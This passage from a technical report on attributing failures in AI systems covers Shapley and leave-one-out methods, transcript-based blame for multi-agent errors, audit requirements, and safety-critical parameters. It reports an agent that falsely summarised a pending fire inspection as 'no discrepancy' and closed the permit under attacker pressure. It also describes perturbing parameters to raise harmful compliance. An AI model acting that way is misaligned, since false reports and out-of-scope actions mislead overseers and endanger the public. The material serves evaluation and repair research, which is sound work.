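Leave-one-out attribution needs only $n+1$ configurations, so it would be preferable to the Shapley value if both led to the same decisions. Lu and colleagues compared the two on teams of four to six agents. The costs below are in US dollars for one run of 100 tasks in all four team structures.

| Tasks | Removal, leave-one-out | Removal, Shapley | Model replacement, leave-one-out | Model replacement, Shapley |
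|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft planning | 213 | 705 | 193 | 912 |
| Office work | 44 | 145 | 53 | 282 |
| Document research | 1,857 | 4,165 | 2,205 | 6,717 |
| Programming | 625 | 1,354 | 716 | 2,013 |

The Shapley value required between 2.2 and 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out, depending on the tasks and the reference state. The difference was smallest for removal, because the extra configurations that the Shapley value requires are mostly small teams, which use fewer tokens. It was largest for model replacement on the office tasks, though the dollar cost there was only 5.3 times as high, presumably because the extra configurations ran more of their agents on the cheap replacement model.

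The rank correlation between the two methods averaged 0.82 for removal, 0.77 for improved prompts and about 0.65 for model replacement. Some of the disagreement is probably noise. When Lu and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on the Minecraft tasks, the two runs' rankings of the configurations correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86. These figures are for configurations rather than agents, so they aren't directly comparable with the correlations between methods, but they suggest that no method could have reached 1. In further experiments with other language models, both methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings.

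For a developer, it matters more whether the leave-one-out ranking, which takes less computation than the Shapley ranking, leads to worse decisions. Lu and colleagues changed the agents one after another in the order of each ranking and averaged the success rate over all the steps. This average was typically 38%, and using the leave-one-out ranking instead of the Shapley ranking lowered it by 0.4 percentage points. The largest loss in any setting was 4 points. This measure makes the rankings look more alike than they are, because every ranking starts with the original team and ends with all the agents changed. Still, the reference state and the team structure had a far larger effect, moving the average between 26% and 49% within a single benchmark. A developer with a limited budget should therefore prioritize choosing the right reference state over computing exact Shapley values.

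These results are for task success. Leave-one-out will probably do worse on failure totals when safeguards overlap, as it did for the team with two duplicate office agents. A developer with overlapping safeguards should also measure the one-at-a-time effects.

### Predicting configurations that nobody has run

A developer can test whether an attribution is faithful by leaving some configurations out of the estimate, predicting their failure totals, and then running them.

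If Anthropic's results with the stronger attacker did not yet include Sonnet 5 with probes and without thinking, a developer could predict that configuration's failure rate in several ways, starting from the 84.94% rate for Opus 5 alone.

| Method | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract the one-at-a-time effects of the model and the probes | −27.6% |
| Multiply the fractions that the two changes leave | 8.1% |
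| Subtract the Shapley values of the two changes | 24.3% |
| Use all two-way interactions, estimated from the other seven configurations | 41.4% |
| Measured result | 37.5% |

The first prediction is impossible, and the second is less than a quarter of the true rate. The Shapley values are also off by 13 points, even though their calculation used the measured result. Opus 5 fails 17.0% of the time behind the probes, and switching to Sonnet 5 more than doubles that rate. Only the prediction with interactions would have shown the developer this increase in advance.

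The developer should choose the test configurations before seeing any results and include the ones most likely to reach users. If the predictions differ from the measured results by more than the error bars, the shares don't describe the system well enough to guide a repair.

An evaluator should compare the predicted totals with the real ones, not only their rankings. Lu and colleagues tested language-model estimates of the effect of removing components, which cost $27 on the Minecraft tasks, compared with $705 for real runs. In the centralized team, one model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the real results, but they were much less accurate than predicting the average for every configuration. The researchers then tried another model with a detailed rubric, a majority vote and self-criticism. In the teams with an orchestrator, these estimates were on average 43 to 47 percentage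 points too high, while the true success rates averaged 11% to 15%.

The test also has to use new measurements. Horovicz reports that removing the tool with the highest score changed the agent's answers 13 times as much as removing the tool with the lowest score (similarity fell by 0.67 compared with 0.05). But AgentSHAP had already run the agent without each tool to calculate the scores, so this comparison mostly repeats measurements used in the estimate. Removing two tools together, in a combination the method had not sampled, would have been a better test.

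### Repairing the top-ranked component

If an attribution is meant to guide the choice of repair, the most direct test is to repair the top-ranked component in one copy of the system, spend similar effort repairing a different component in another copy, and compare the two copies on new tests.

The second repair is essential because a successful repair of one component would seem to confirm any attribution that ranked it first. In the example of the thousand requests, perfecting either the model or the filter prevents all 20 remaining failures. New tests matter because a component can rank first partly by luck, and repairing it will then prevent fewer failures than the original measurements suggest.

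Lu and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared ways to choose which agent's prompt to improve. They estimated the attributions on 100 tasks per benchmark and evaluated the repairs on 200 others. They tested a leave-one-out ranking as well as the two Shapley rankings.

| How the researchers chose the agent | Success rate after the repair |
|---|---|
| Shapley value under removal | 44.2% |
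| Leave-one-out effect of the improved prompt | 48.0% |
| Shapley value of the improved prompt | 49.1% |

Measuring the effect of the planned repair instead of removal gained 3.8 points, even with the leave-one-out method. Averaging over all configurations, as the Shapley value does, added only 1.1 points more. Leave-one-out used 79% fewer tokens than computing the Shapley value of the improved prompt, and 12% fewer than computing the Shapley value under removal.

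The advantage was largest on the office tasks, where improving the top-ranked agent raised the success rate by 11 points, compared with 4 points for the agent chosen by removal. Improving the top two agents raised it by 15 points, and improving all six raised it by 18. On the document-research tasks, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. The comparison doesn't include an agent chosen at random, so it is good evidence that one ranking is better than the other, but not that either is much better than guessing.

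### What an auditor needs

Regulators have started to ask developers for the causes of serious incidents, but not for attributions of test failures. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, agree to provide a root cause analysis. It must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Companies can leave this analysis out of the initial report, due within two to 15 days depending on the harm, but must include it in the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

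A written account of what went wrong would satisfy this clause, even if the developer tested no other configurations. However, signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, their safety mitigations and, as far as they know, how the model fits into larger systems. They must provide these descriptions to the EU's AI Office on request. There is good reason to keep such records in advance. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that contains these rules, the relevant information may be scattered or lost by the time a developer learns of an incident.

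California's reporting rules for large AI developers, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), appear to be less demanding. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, lists the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a short and plain statement among the contents of a report. None of these three items requires a root cause analysis.

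An auditor would need considerably more to judge a claim such as "the new model accounts for 48% of the improvement". A developer who makes such a claim should publish:

- The number of attempts and failures in every configuration it ran, by scenario, including configurations that didn't work. With these counts, the auditor can recalculate the division under any rule.
- The reference state of each component, described precisely enough for someone else to rebuild it, with evidence that each configuration ran as labelled.
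- The smallest and largest credit that each component gets in any order. For the 48% that the change of model gets in Anthropic's September data, the range is 6% to 98%.
- The interactions, especially any that are large enough to change the sign of a component's effect.
- Error bars from resampling scenarios, along with the errors of any predictions for configurations left out of the estimate.

For ten components and 40 scenarios, the complete table of counts has 40,960 rows, which is a small file. If publishing the table would show attackers which configurations are weakest, the developer can give it to the auditor in confidence and publish everything else.

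## Attributing single failures from transcripts

A developer can read the transcript of each failed run, judge which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step, and count how often each agent gets the blame. Unlike running the system in many configurations, this takes no new runs. The transcripts also contain details that a failure total leaves out, such as what one agent told another just before the run went wrong.

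A language model can read transcripts much faster than people can. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transcript of nine steps takes about 16 seconds and costs about 12 cents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in the field's best-known dataset, or nearly half an hour per failure.

### The earliest decisive error

Most of this work uses a definition from the paper that introduced the dataset, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run $\tau$, keep everything before step $t$, and replace agent $i$'s mistaken action at that step with a correct one. If the corrected run succeeds, the mistake is a decisive error. A run can contain several, in which case Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest. With $C(\tau)$ as the set of all decisive errors, the blame goes to

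$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t.$$

Suppose a team of agents answers a customer's email. A Reader copies another customer's address into the shared notes, a Writer includes it in the reply, and a Reviewer approves the reply without checking it. Correcting any one of these mistakes would have prevented the leak, so all three are decisive, and the rule attributes the failure to the Reader, whose mistake came first.

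This is sequential attribution applied to a single run. If the developer corrects the mistakes in the order they happened, correcting the Reader's mistake prevents the failure, so the other two corrections have no further effect.

| Rule | Reader | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the earliest mistake first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the latest mistake first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

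Going in order of time makes some sense, because early mistakes often cause later ones. The Writer would never have seen the address if the Reader hadn't copied it. But the Reviewer is there to catch other agents' mistakes, and a rule that blames the earliest error will rarely blame an agent that acts last. Filters on finished answers also act last, so the rule tends to make safeguards look better than they are.

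The rule is also ambiguous when either of two mistakes would have caused the failure on its own, so two people could agree on what happened in a run and still reach different verdicts. Suppose two agents each email the address to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after a correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that nobody makes another mistake, correcting the first email also removes the second, and the first sender gets all the blame. Zhu and colleagues, however, call a mistake trivial if a later, unavoidable one would have caused the failure anyway. Under their definition, it might be that neither sender is to blame.

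### Scores on the same 184 failures

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The tasks are questions that need research, often on the web, so the runs failed because the systems didn't answer correctly, not because they violated safety requirements. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents behind 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and average more than 50 steps.

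One study tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. The model read the whole transcript at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

In RAFFLES, one model proposes a step and argues that it contains a mistake, that no earlier mistake was decisive, and that correcting the proposed step would have changed the outcome. Separate evaluators score each of these three arguments from 0 to 100, and a fourth score rates the proposal against the transcript. The first model revises its answer until the four scores total more than 350 or it runs out of attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4, RAFFLES found the right step in 51.6% of the algorithm's runs and 27.6% of Magentic-One's.

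The more recent *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traces how a suspicious step affected the final answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in the 2025 dataset paper | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 44.0% |
| Whole transcript at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

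The 44.0% combines the two RAFFLES results, or 81 of the 184 runs. The last two rows use the same model, so most of DeFA's improvement in finding the right step comes from its method. A newer model that reads the whole transcript at once still finds the right step less than a fifth of the time.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer through the points where one agent handed work to another. In the paper's four main comparisons, this method was more accurate than ten older ones, including RAFFLES. It beat the most accurate of them by only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points, but used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The paper doesn't compare it with DeFA, so it isn't clear which is better.

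### When the label is in doubt

These scores measure agreement with human labels, and the labelers were often unsure. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators marked 15% to 30% of their verdicts as uncertain, then settled them by discussion.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the labelled failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents had failed together, as when an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a button that didn't exist and the agent clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear mistake at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered certain but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

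*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label. Three experts marked every step they thought helped cause the failure in 289 transcripts, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Instead of choosing one step, the paper ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. It attributes earlier models' poor scores to benchmarks that accept only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-5 also missed almost half of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain.

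Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 runs that had succeeded until someone inserted an error. The inserted error is definitely a cause, although a later agent might have been able to catch it. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 sampled runs, compared with 52.7% of the natural failures in the older dataset.

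The higher score may not mean models are better at finding the causes of such failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of one step at a time. It couldn't compare steps, so it couldn't detect, for example, that an agent had declared a book ready before finding it. It still found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in the two systems that record their reasoning. In one of those systems, the recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

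On another dataset, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones. Before using a model as a judge, a developer should therefore test it on natural failures from the system it will judge.

### Editing the suspected step and rerunning

Blaming a failure on one step in a transcript implies that the run would have succeeded with a different action at that step. DoVer tests this prediction. It divides a failed run into trials, each starting when the team makes a new plan. For each trial, a language model names a suspicious step and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction from the orchestrator. DoVer then restores the state of the system at that step, makes the edit and lets the team continue. Ma and colleagues reran each edit three times and counted a suspicion as confirmed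 if at least two reruns succeeded.

| Tasks | Solved before any edits | Edited trials | Successful reruns | Suspicions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 2 of 28 | 72 | 17.6% | 15% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 3 of 29 | 99 | 17.6% | 16% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 19 of 45 | 63 | 27.5% | 35% |
| Mathematics problems | 2,186 of 2,400 | 198 | 49.0% | not given |

Ma and colleagues summarize these results by saying that 18% to 28% of failed trials became successes, and that 49% did in mathematics. These are percentages of reruns, not of failed tasks, and one task could have several edited trials.

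Some of the reruns would have succeeded without an edit, because language models don't behave the same way every time. The "solved before any edits" column gives a rough idea of how many. In the two Who&When sets, the team solved 5 of 57 tasks, or 9%. If each unedited rerun had the same 9% chance of success, at least two of three would succeed about 2% of the time. Ma and colleagues observed 15% or 16%, so the edits almost certainly helped in these sets.

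On the easier tasks, the team solved 42% at the first attempt, and the same calculation gives 38%, slightly more than the 35% of suspicions confirmed. The tasks that failed were probably harder than average, so luck can't explain all the confirmations, but it could explain many of them. The 49% for mathematics is even harder to interpret because the team had solved 91% of the problems without help. A developer who uses this method should also rerun each trial without an edit and compare the two success rates.

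Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, also call for unedited reruns to check that the restored system behaves like the original. They found no such measurement in the rerun methods they reviewed, including DoVer. In their own test, they saved 24 states of a system whose tools failed at random. The restored copies all agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the system's position in its random number sequence. The final result never changed, so such differences may matter little for a count of failures, but they can matter a lot for a claim about one step.

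Several edits could each repair the same task, as with the three mistakes in the email example. A successful rerun then confirms that the edited step was decisive, but does not rule out that other steps were too.

Between 29% and 67% of DoVer's hypotheses remained inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the correction. One edit told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive. The verdicts were about individual steps, so someone who only counts them by agent could easily miss that the system needed better tools.

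### Imagining the run without an agent

Reruns cost money, so some researchers ask a language model to estimate the results instead. Lu and colleagues had language-model judges predict how Minecraft planning teams would do without some of their agents, and the predictions were wrong 30% to 52% of the time.

Stronger models weren't consistently better judges. In the team whose agents share their findings without an orchestrator, GPT-5-mini's estimates accounted for 78% of the variation in success between combinations ($R^2=0.78$). GPT-5.4, the more capable model, had an $R^2$ of −10.21, which is worse than predicting the average for every combination. In the hybrid team, none of the four judges ranked the combinations much better than chance.

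Removing an agent is a bigger change than correcting one action, so these error rates don't apply directly to verdicts about single steps. But both tasks require a model to predict the outcome of a run that never happened, and the judges in this test mostly erred by predicting success where the real team failed. A judge with the same bias would treat too many mistakes as decisive. It would tend to blame steps that come too early if the rule is to pick the earliest decisive error.

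### What 170 unsafe episodes have in common

Most of this research concerns wrong answers, but Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to safety tests in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, in which another model pressured the agent for up to four turns. A judge rated 47.1% of the episodes unsafe on average. For each of 170 unsafe episodes, they then identified the earliest unsafe decision, the limit it violated and what the agent should have done instead.

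| Primary cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about its own authority | 48 |
| Giving in to pressure from the attacker | 40 |
| Misinterpreting the context | 29 |
| Not thinking through the consequences | 26 |
| Other causes | 27 |

In one episode, the agent had to review a building permit whose records showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. The agent read the records, wrote a summary claiming there was no discrepancy, and closed the permit when the attacker cited the summary. Jia and colleagues mark the closing of the permit as the earliest unsafe decision. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the blame could fall one turn earlier, on the false summary, because an accurate one might have stopped the agent from going further. A developer could also prevent the failure without changing the model, by making the permit software block closure while an inspection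 is pending.

The table is useful as a list of things to fix, but it is weak evidence about causes. The attacker applied pressure in safe episodes too, so finding pressure in a transcript doesn't show that it caused the failure. Jia and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment that changed the agent's instructions. Most models showed less unsafe behavior when told that out-of-scope actions were prohibited than when told that they were trusted to act independently.

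The 170 episodes are also only about 1.4% of the unsafe ones, and Jia and colleagues chose them to cover every model and type of risk, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. They report that 54.7% of the failures began within the first two turns. Episodes were limited to four turns, so this is close to what we would expect if failures were equally likely to begin in any turn.

Human annotators sometimes disagreed even about whether an episode was unsafe. In a separate check of 160 episodes, pairs of annotators agreed 80% of the time. When they agreed, the judge gave the same label in 85% of cases.

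### Sharing a failure among actions over time

Responsibility for a single failure can also be divided among all the actions that led to it. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to do this for a failed task. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does the same for disasters such as runaway inflation, market crashes and polarized social networks in simulated societies of language-model agents.

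One method treats every action by every agent at every time step as a separate component. Its reference state is a safe action chosen by an expert. To measure a configuration, it reruns the simulation with some of the recorded actions and safe replacements for the rest, then calculates the risk at the time the disaster happened. The Shapley values add up to the risk with all the recorded actions minus the risk when every action is safe. Adding them up by agent shows which agent contributed most, and by time step shows when the danger arose.

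Four agents acting over five time steps take 20 actions, which already gives more than a million configurations. Tang and colleagues therefore estimate the values from 1,000 samples. In simulations small enough for them to calculate the exact values, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values typically exceeded 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. This measure depends mostly on the largest values, so the estimates for minor actions could be considerably less accurate.

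In the economy simulation, agents had usually taken most of the actions behind the disaster long before it happened. With GPT-4o mini, for example, actions in the first 30% of the run accounted for 90% of the risk needed to count as a disaster. In the social network simulation, the risk built up almost entirely at the end. The earliest-error rule would identify only one step in either case, so it would not show this difference.

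The method requires experts to specify a safe alternative for every action, which reading a transcript does not. It also replays the recorded actions exactly, even when their circumstances have changed. For example, a trader who sold in a panic still sells in a configuration where nothing caused the panic. The values therefore describe how the recorded actions combined to produce the disaster. DoVer instead lets the agents react to a correction and measures what they do next.

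### From verdicts to a failure total

Suppose the email team leaks private data in 100 test runs, and only the Reader and the Reviewer make mistakes. A perfect judge names the earliest decisive error in each run.

| Decisive errors in the run | Failures | Agent blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's and Reviewer's | 60 | Reader |
| Reader's only | 15 | Reader |
| Reviewer's only | 25 | Reviewer |

The tally is 75 for the Reader and 25 for the Reviewer, but a perfect Reader would prevent 75 of the failures and a perfect Reviewer would prevent 85. The tally therefore ranks the two repairs in the wrong order, even though every verdict is correct, and a developer who relied on it would probably repair the Reader first.

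If the verdicts are right, correcting an agent's mistakes would prevent at least as many of these failures as the agent's count. For an agent that always acts last, like the Reviewer, the true number can be much higher.

Real judges also make mistakes. If a judge named the right agent 72% of the time, about as often as DeFA does, and the other agent the rest of the time, the expected tally would be 61 to 39. Such random errors make the agents look more alike. A judge that favors early steps or a particular agent would distort the tally, and more transcripts wouldn't correct the distortion.

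A tally can also reflect the choice of tests more than the behavior of the system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks on agents came through an outside service's response, but 84.6% of the test tasks they could classify used that route. After they adjusted for the type of attack and behavior, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files and similar routes. The uncertainty range was 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

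To detect this problem, the developer has to count the same features in successful runs. A mistake that appears in 80% of failures explains little if it also appears in 80% of successes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of 150 transcripts in which failures to verify results were also common in successful runs.

The dependence on order is easier to fix, because the judge can list every decisive error in a run instead of only the earliest. In the example, the counts would then be 75 for the Reader and 85 for the Reviewer. They add up to 160 for 100 failures, but each is the number of those failures that a perfect version of that agent would prevent. The developer can check a sample of the verdicts by editing and rerunning, then build the most promising repair and run it on the full test set. The full run is necessary because a stricter Reviewer might also block replies that were fine, which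 transcripts of failed runs can't show.

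## Attributing failures to parts inside one model

Configuration tests and transcripts treat a language model as a single component. When they show that most failures depend on the model, its developer may want to know which part to repair.

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and an MLP block, whose thousands of neurons process the information at each position. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum. After the last layer, the model converts that sum into a score for each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the heads and neurons respond.

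Any of these parts can be a component in an attribution, but there are too many to test every combination. Just 300 neurons have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most researchers measure something other than failures, usually how far the right answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's, because this gap reveals changes too small to alter the answer.

### What takes the place of a missing part

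Later parts of a running network use a neuron's output, so researchers cannot simply remove the neuron. Instead, they overwrite the neuron's output, or activation, with another value, which serves as the reference state.

The simplest replacement for a part's output is zero. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, caution that this doesn't really remove the part, since it pushes the network into states it doesn't normally reach. A second choice is the part's average output over many inputs, which *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses for attention heads and MLP blocks. In this reference state, the part no longer responds to the input. A third choice is the part's output on a different input. If a harmful request and a harmless one have nearly the same wording, swapping the part's activations between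 them tests whether the part carries the difference.

These choices can give very different results for the same neuron. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them on one scale, where +1 is the normal output and −1 is the output for the opposite case. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, and its average over a dataset is 5. For a true statement, replacing the output with the average moves it from +1 to +0.5, and replacing it with the output for a false statement moves it to −1. Setting it to zero moves it to −2, well past what a false statement would produce. If the effect on the answer is proportional to the move, setting the neuron to zero makes it look six times as important as using the average does.

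Overwriting parts one by one takes a separate run for each. A gradient estimate covers all of them in a single backward pass through the network, which calculates how fast the result $\ell$ would change if each part's output changed slightly. With $h_i$ as the part's normal output and $h_i'$ as its reference output, the estimated effect is

$$s_i=(h_i-h_i')\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}.$$

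The estimate is exact for a multilinear total, such as that of the thousand requests, but a network's output often doesn't change in proportion to a change in one part. If a model's probability of refusing is so close to 1 that a slight change in a part barely affects it, the gradient is close to zero even for a part that the refusal depends on. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from the reference input to the actual one, which is the idea behind the Aumann-Shapley method.

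### Scores for thousands of parts

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to image classifiers. The components in the larger network were 17,216 filters, each a group of neurons that detects one visual pattern, and the reference state was a filter's average output. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random orders and used two shortcuts, each of which reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten. They stopped following an order once the network had practically stopped working, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100.

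Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the method to look for filters that made the network vulnerable to attacks. The total they divided among the filters was the attack success rate minus the accuracy on ordinary images. Each filter's value was, by additivity, its contribution to successful attacks minus its contribution to accuracy. A filter that the network needs for everything would therefore not rank as dangerous just because attacks also depend on it. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack.

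Shah and colleagues' method, component attribution by regression, starts from the prediction that a developer wants to make:

1. Remove a random 5% or 10% of the parts and record the network's output for one input.
2. Repeat this with tens of thousands of different random selections.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which parts are present. Each part's coefficient is its score.

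The sum of the remaining parts' scores, plus a constant, is meant to predict the output after any removal. In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using selections of parts that they had not used to fit the regression. For a network with 22,720 filters, the correlation between predicted and real outputs was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out scores.

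Later work has moved toward language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns an ordering of the parts by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random number $k$, leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scoring parts alone, and replaces the outputs of the others with those from a paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. In September 2026 the method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares ways of finding the parts responsible for a behavior. Its average score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests skills such as arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions, not safety.

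### When other parts compensate

Removing a part shows its full contribution only if the other parts keep doing what they did before. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the other parts often change what they do. They tested a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain athlete played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how far the score fell once all the later layers had responded.

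The fall was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. It should have been at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that rely on it. When an attention layer lost its normal output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer there contributed 10 points directly, removing it would lower the score by about 3.

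Leave-one-out attribution had the same problem with the two identical office agents, but a network can compensate in two ways. In the invented example below, the main part adds 10 points to the right answer. A backup adds 7 points only when the main part is missing, whereas a counterweight always cancels 70% of what the main part adds.

| | Main part and backup | Main part and counterweight |
|---|---|---|
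| Score of the full network | 10 | 3 |
| Score without the main part | 7 | 0 |
| Score without the other part | 10 | 10 |
| Score without either | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the main part | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Shapley value of the other part | 3.5 | −3.5 |

In both networks, the main part has a direct effect of 10, a leave-one-out effect of 3 and a Shapley value of 6.5, so a researcher who studied only that part couldn't distinguish the networks. But removing the backup from one network leaves the score unchanged, while removing the counterweight from the other more than triples it.

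Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is usually a counterweight. They asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. Instead of removing these core neurons, the researchers changed their signal in steps and measured the contribution of later parts at each step. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Most of the contributions followed a straight line instead:

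$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the core's position on the scale from +1 to −1, $E_r$ is the contribution of part $r$ to the correct verdict, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is that part's contribution when the core carries no signal. A part with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted contributions at steps left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91.

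This is good evidence for counterweights in true-or-false questions, but Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Their results also don't rule out genuine backups. In the models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later parts by more than the sum of the separate changes, because each neuron still carried the signal when only the other was weakened.

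A developer may be able to predict some of these relationships without removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues compared what a core neuron writes into the running sum with what each later part reads from it. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calculates how strongly each part influences later ones, then cuts that communication and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Within a layer, the calculated influence correlated with the damage at 0.72 to 0.96. Neither study measured safety failures.

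### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, rank single parameters by their effect on safety. They define a model's safety $S(\theta)$ as the average probability, according to a judge model, that its response to a harmful request is safe. The Expected Safety Impact of parameter $\theta_i$ is

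$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

The gradient measures how fast safety changes as the parameter changes, and the standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ estimates how far the parameter is likely to move. Each parameter has only one value in a finished model, so the standard deviation presumably comes from a group of related parameters. Older rankings are based on the assumption that all parameters move equally far or in proportion to their size.

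The gradient is hard to calculate because a model writes by choosing one discrete token at a time, and a discrete choice has no gradient. Qi and colleagues replace each choice with a weighted blend of tokens, which the judge can score, so the gradient can pass from the judge's score back to every parameter.

To test the ranking, they randomly disturbed the top-ranked parameters and counted how often the model fully complied with harmful requests, so nonsense responses would not have counted as failures. Disturbing the top-ranked 1% of parameters in one version of Llama 3 raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.1%. The rate rose to 37.6% with the best older ranking and to 15.6% with randomly chosen parameters. The new ranking also produced the highest failure rate in the other seven models.

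The high-ranking parameters were mostly in the middle layers of ordinary models, especially in the part of attention that determines what information a head passes on. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token, they were mostly in the late MLP blocks. A developer therefore can't assume that the parts identified in one model have counterparts in another.

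### Whether the scores add up to a failure total

ESI scores can't be summed to a failure total, because the formula drops the sign of each parameter's effect. If raising one parameter makes the model safer and raising another makes it equally less safe, the sum counts both effects instead of canceling them. ESI also has no reference state, since the standard deviation is a typical distance, not a particular value that the parameter changes to.

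The disturbance test shows another limit of the formula, in which the effect of a change is proportional to its size. If this were always true, random disturbances, which raise some parameters and lower others, should make a model safer about as often as less safe. But failures rose in all eight models, so most of the damage must come from effects the formula leaves out, such as interactions between parameters. The ranking can still be useful, but the scores don't predict how much the failure rate will change.

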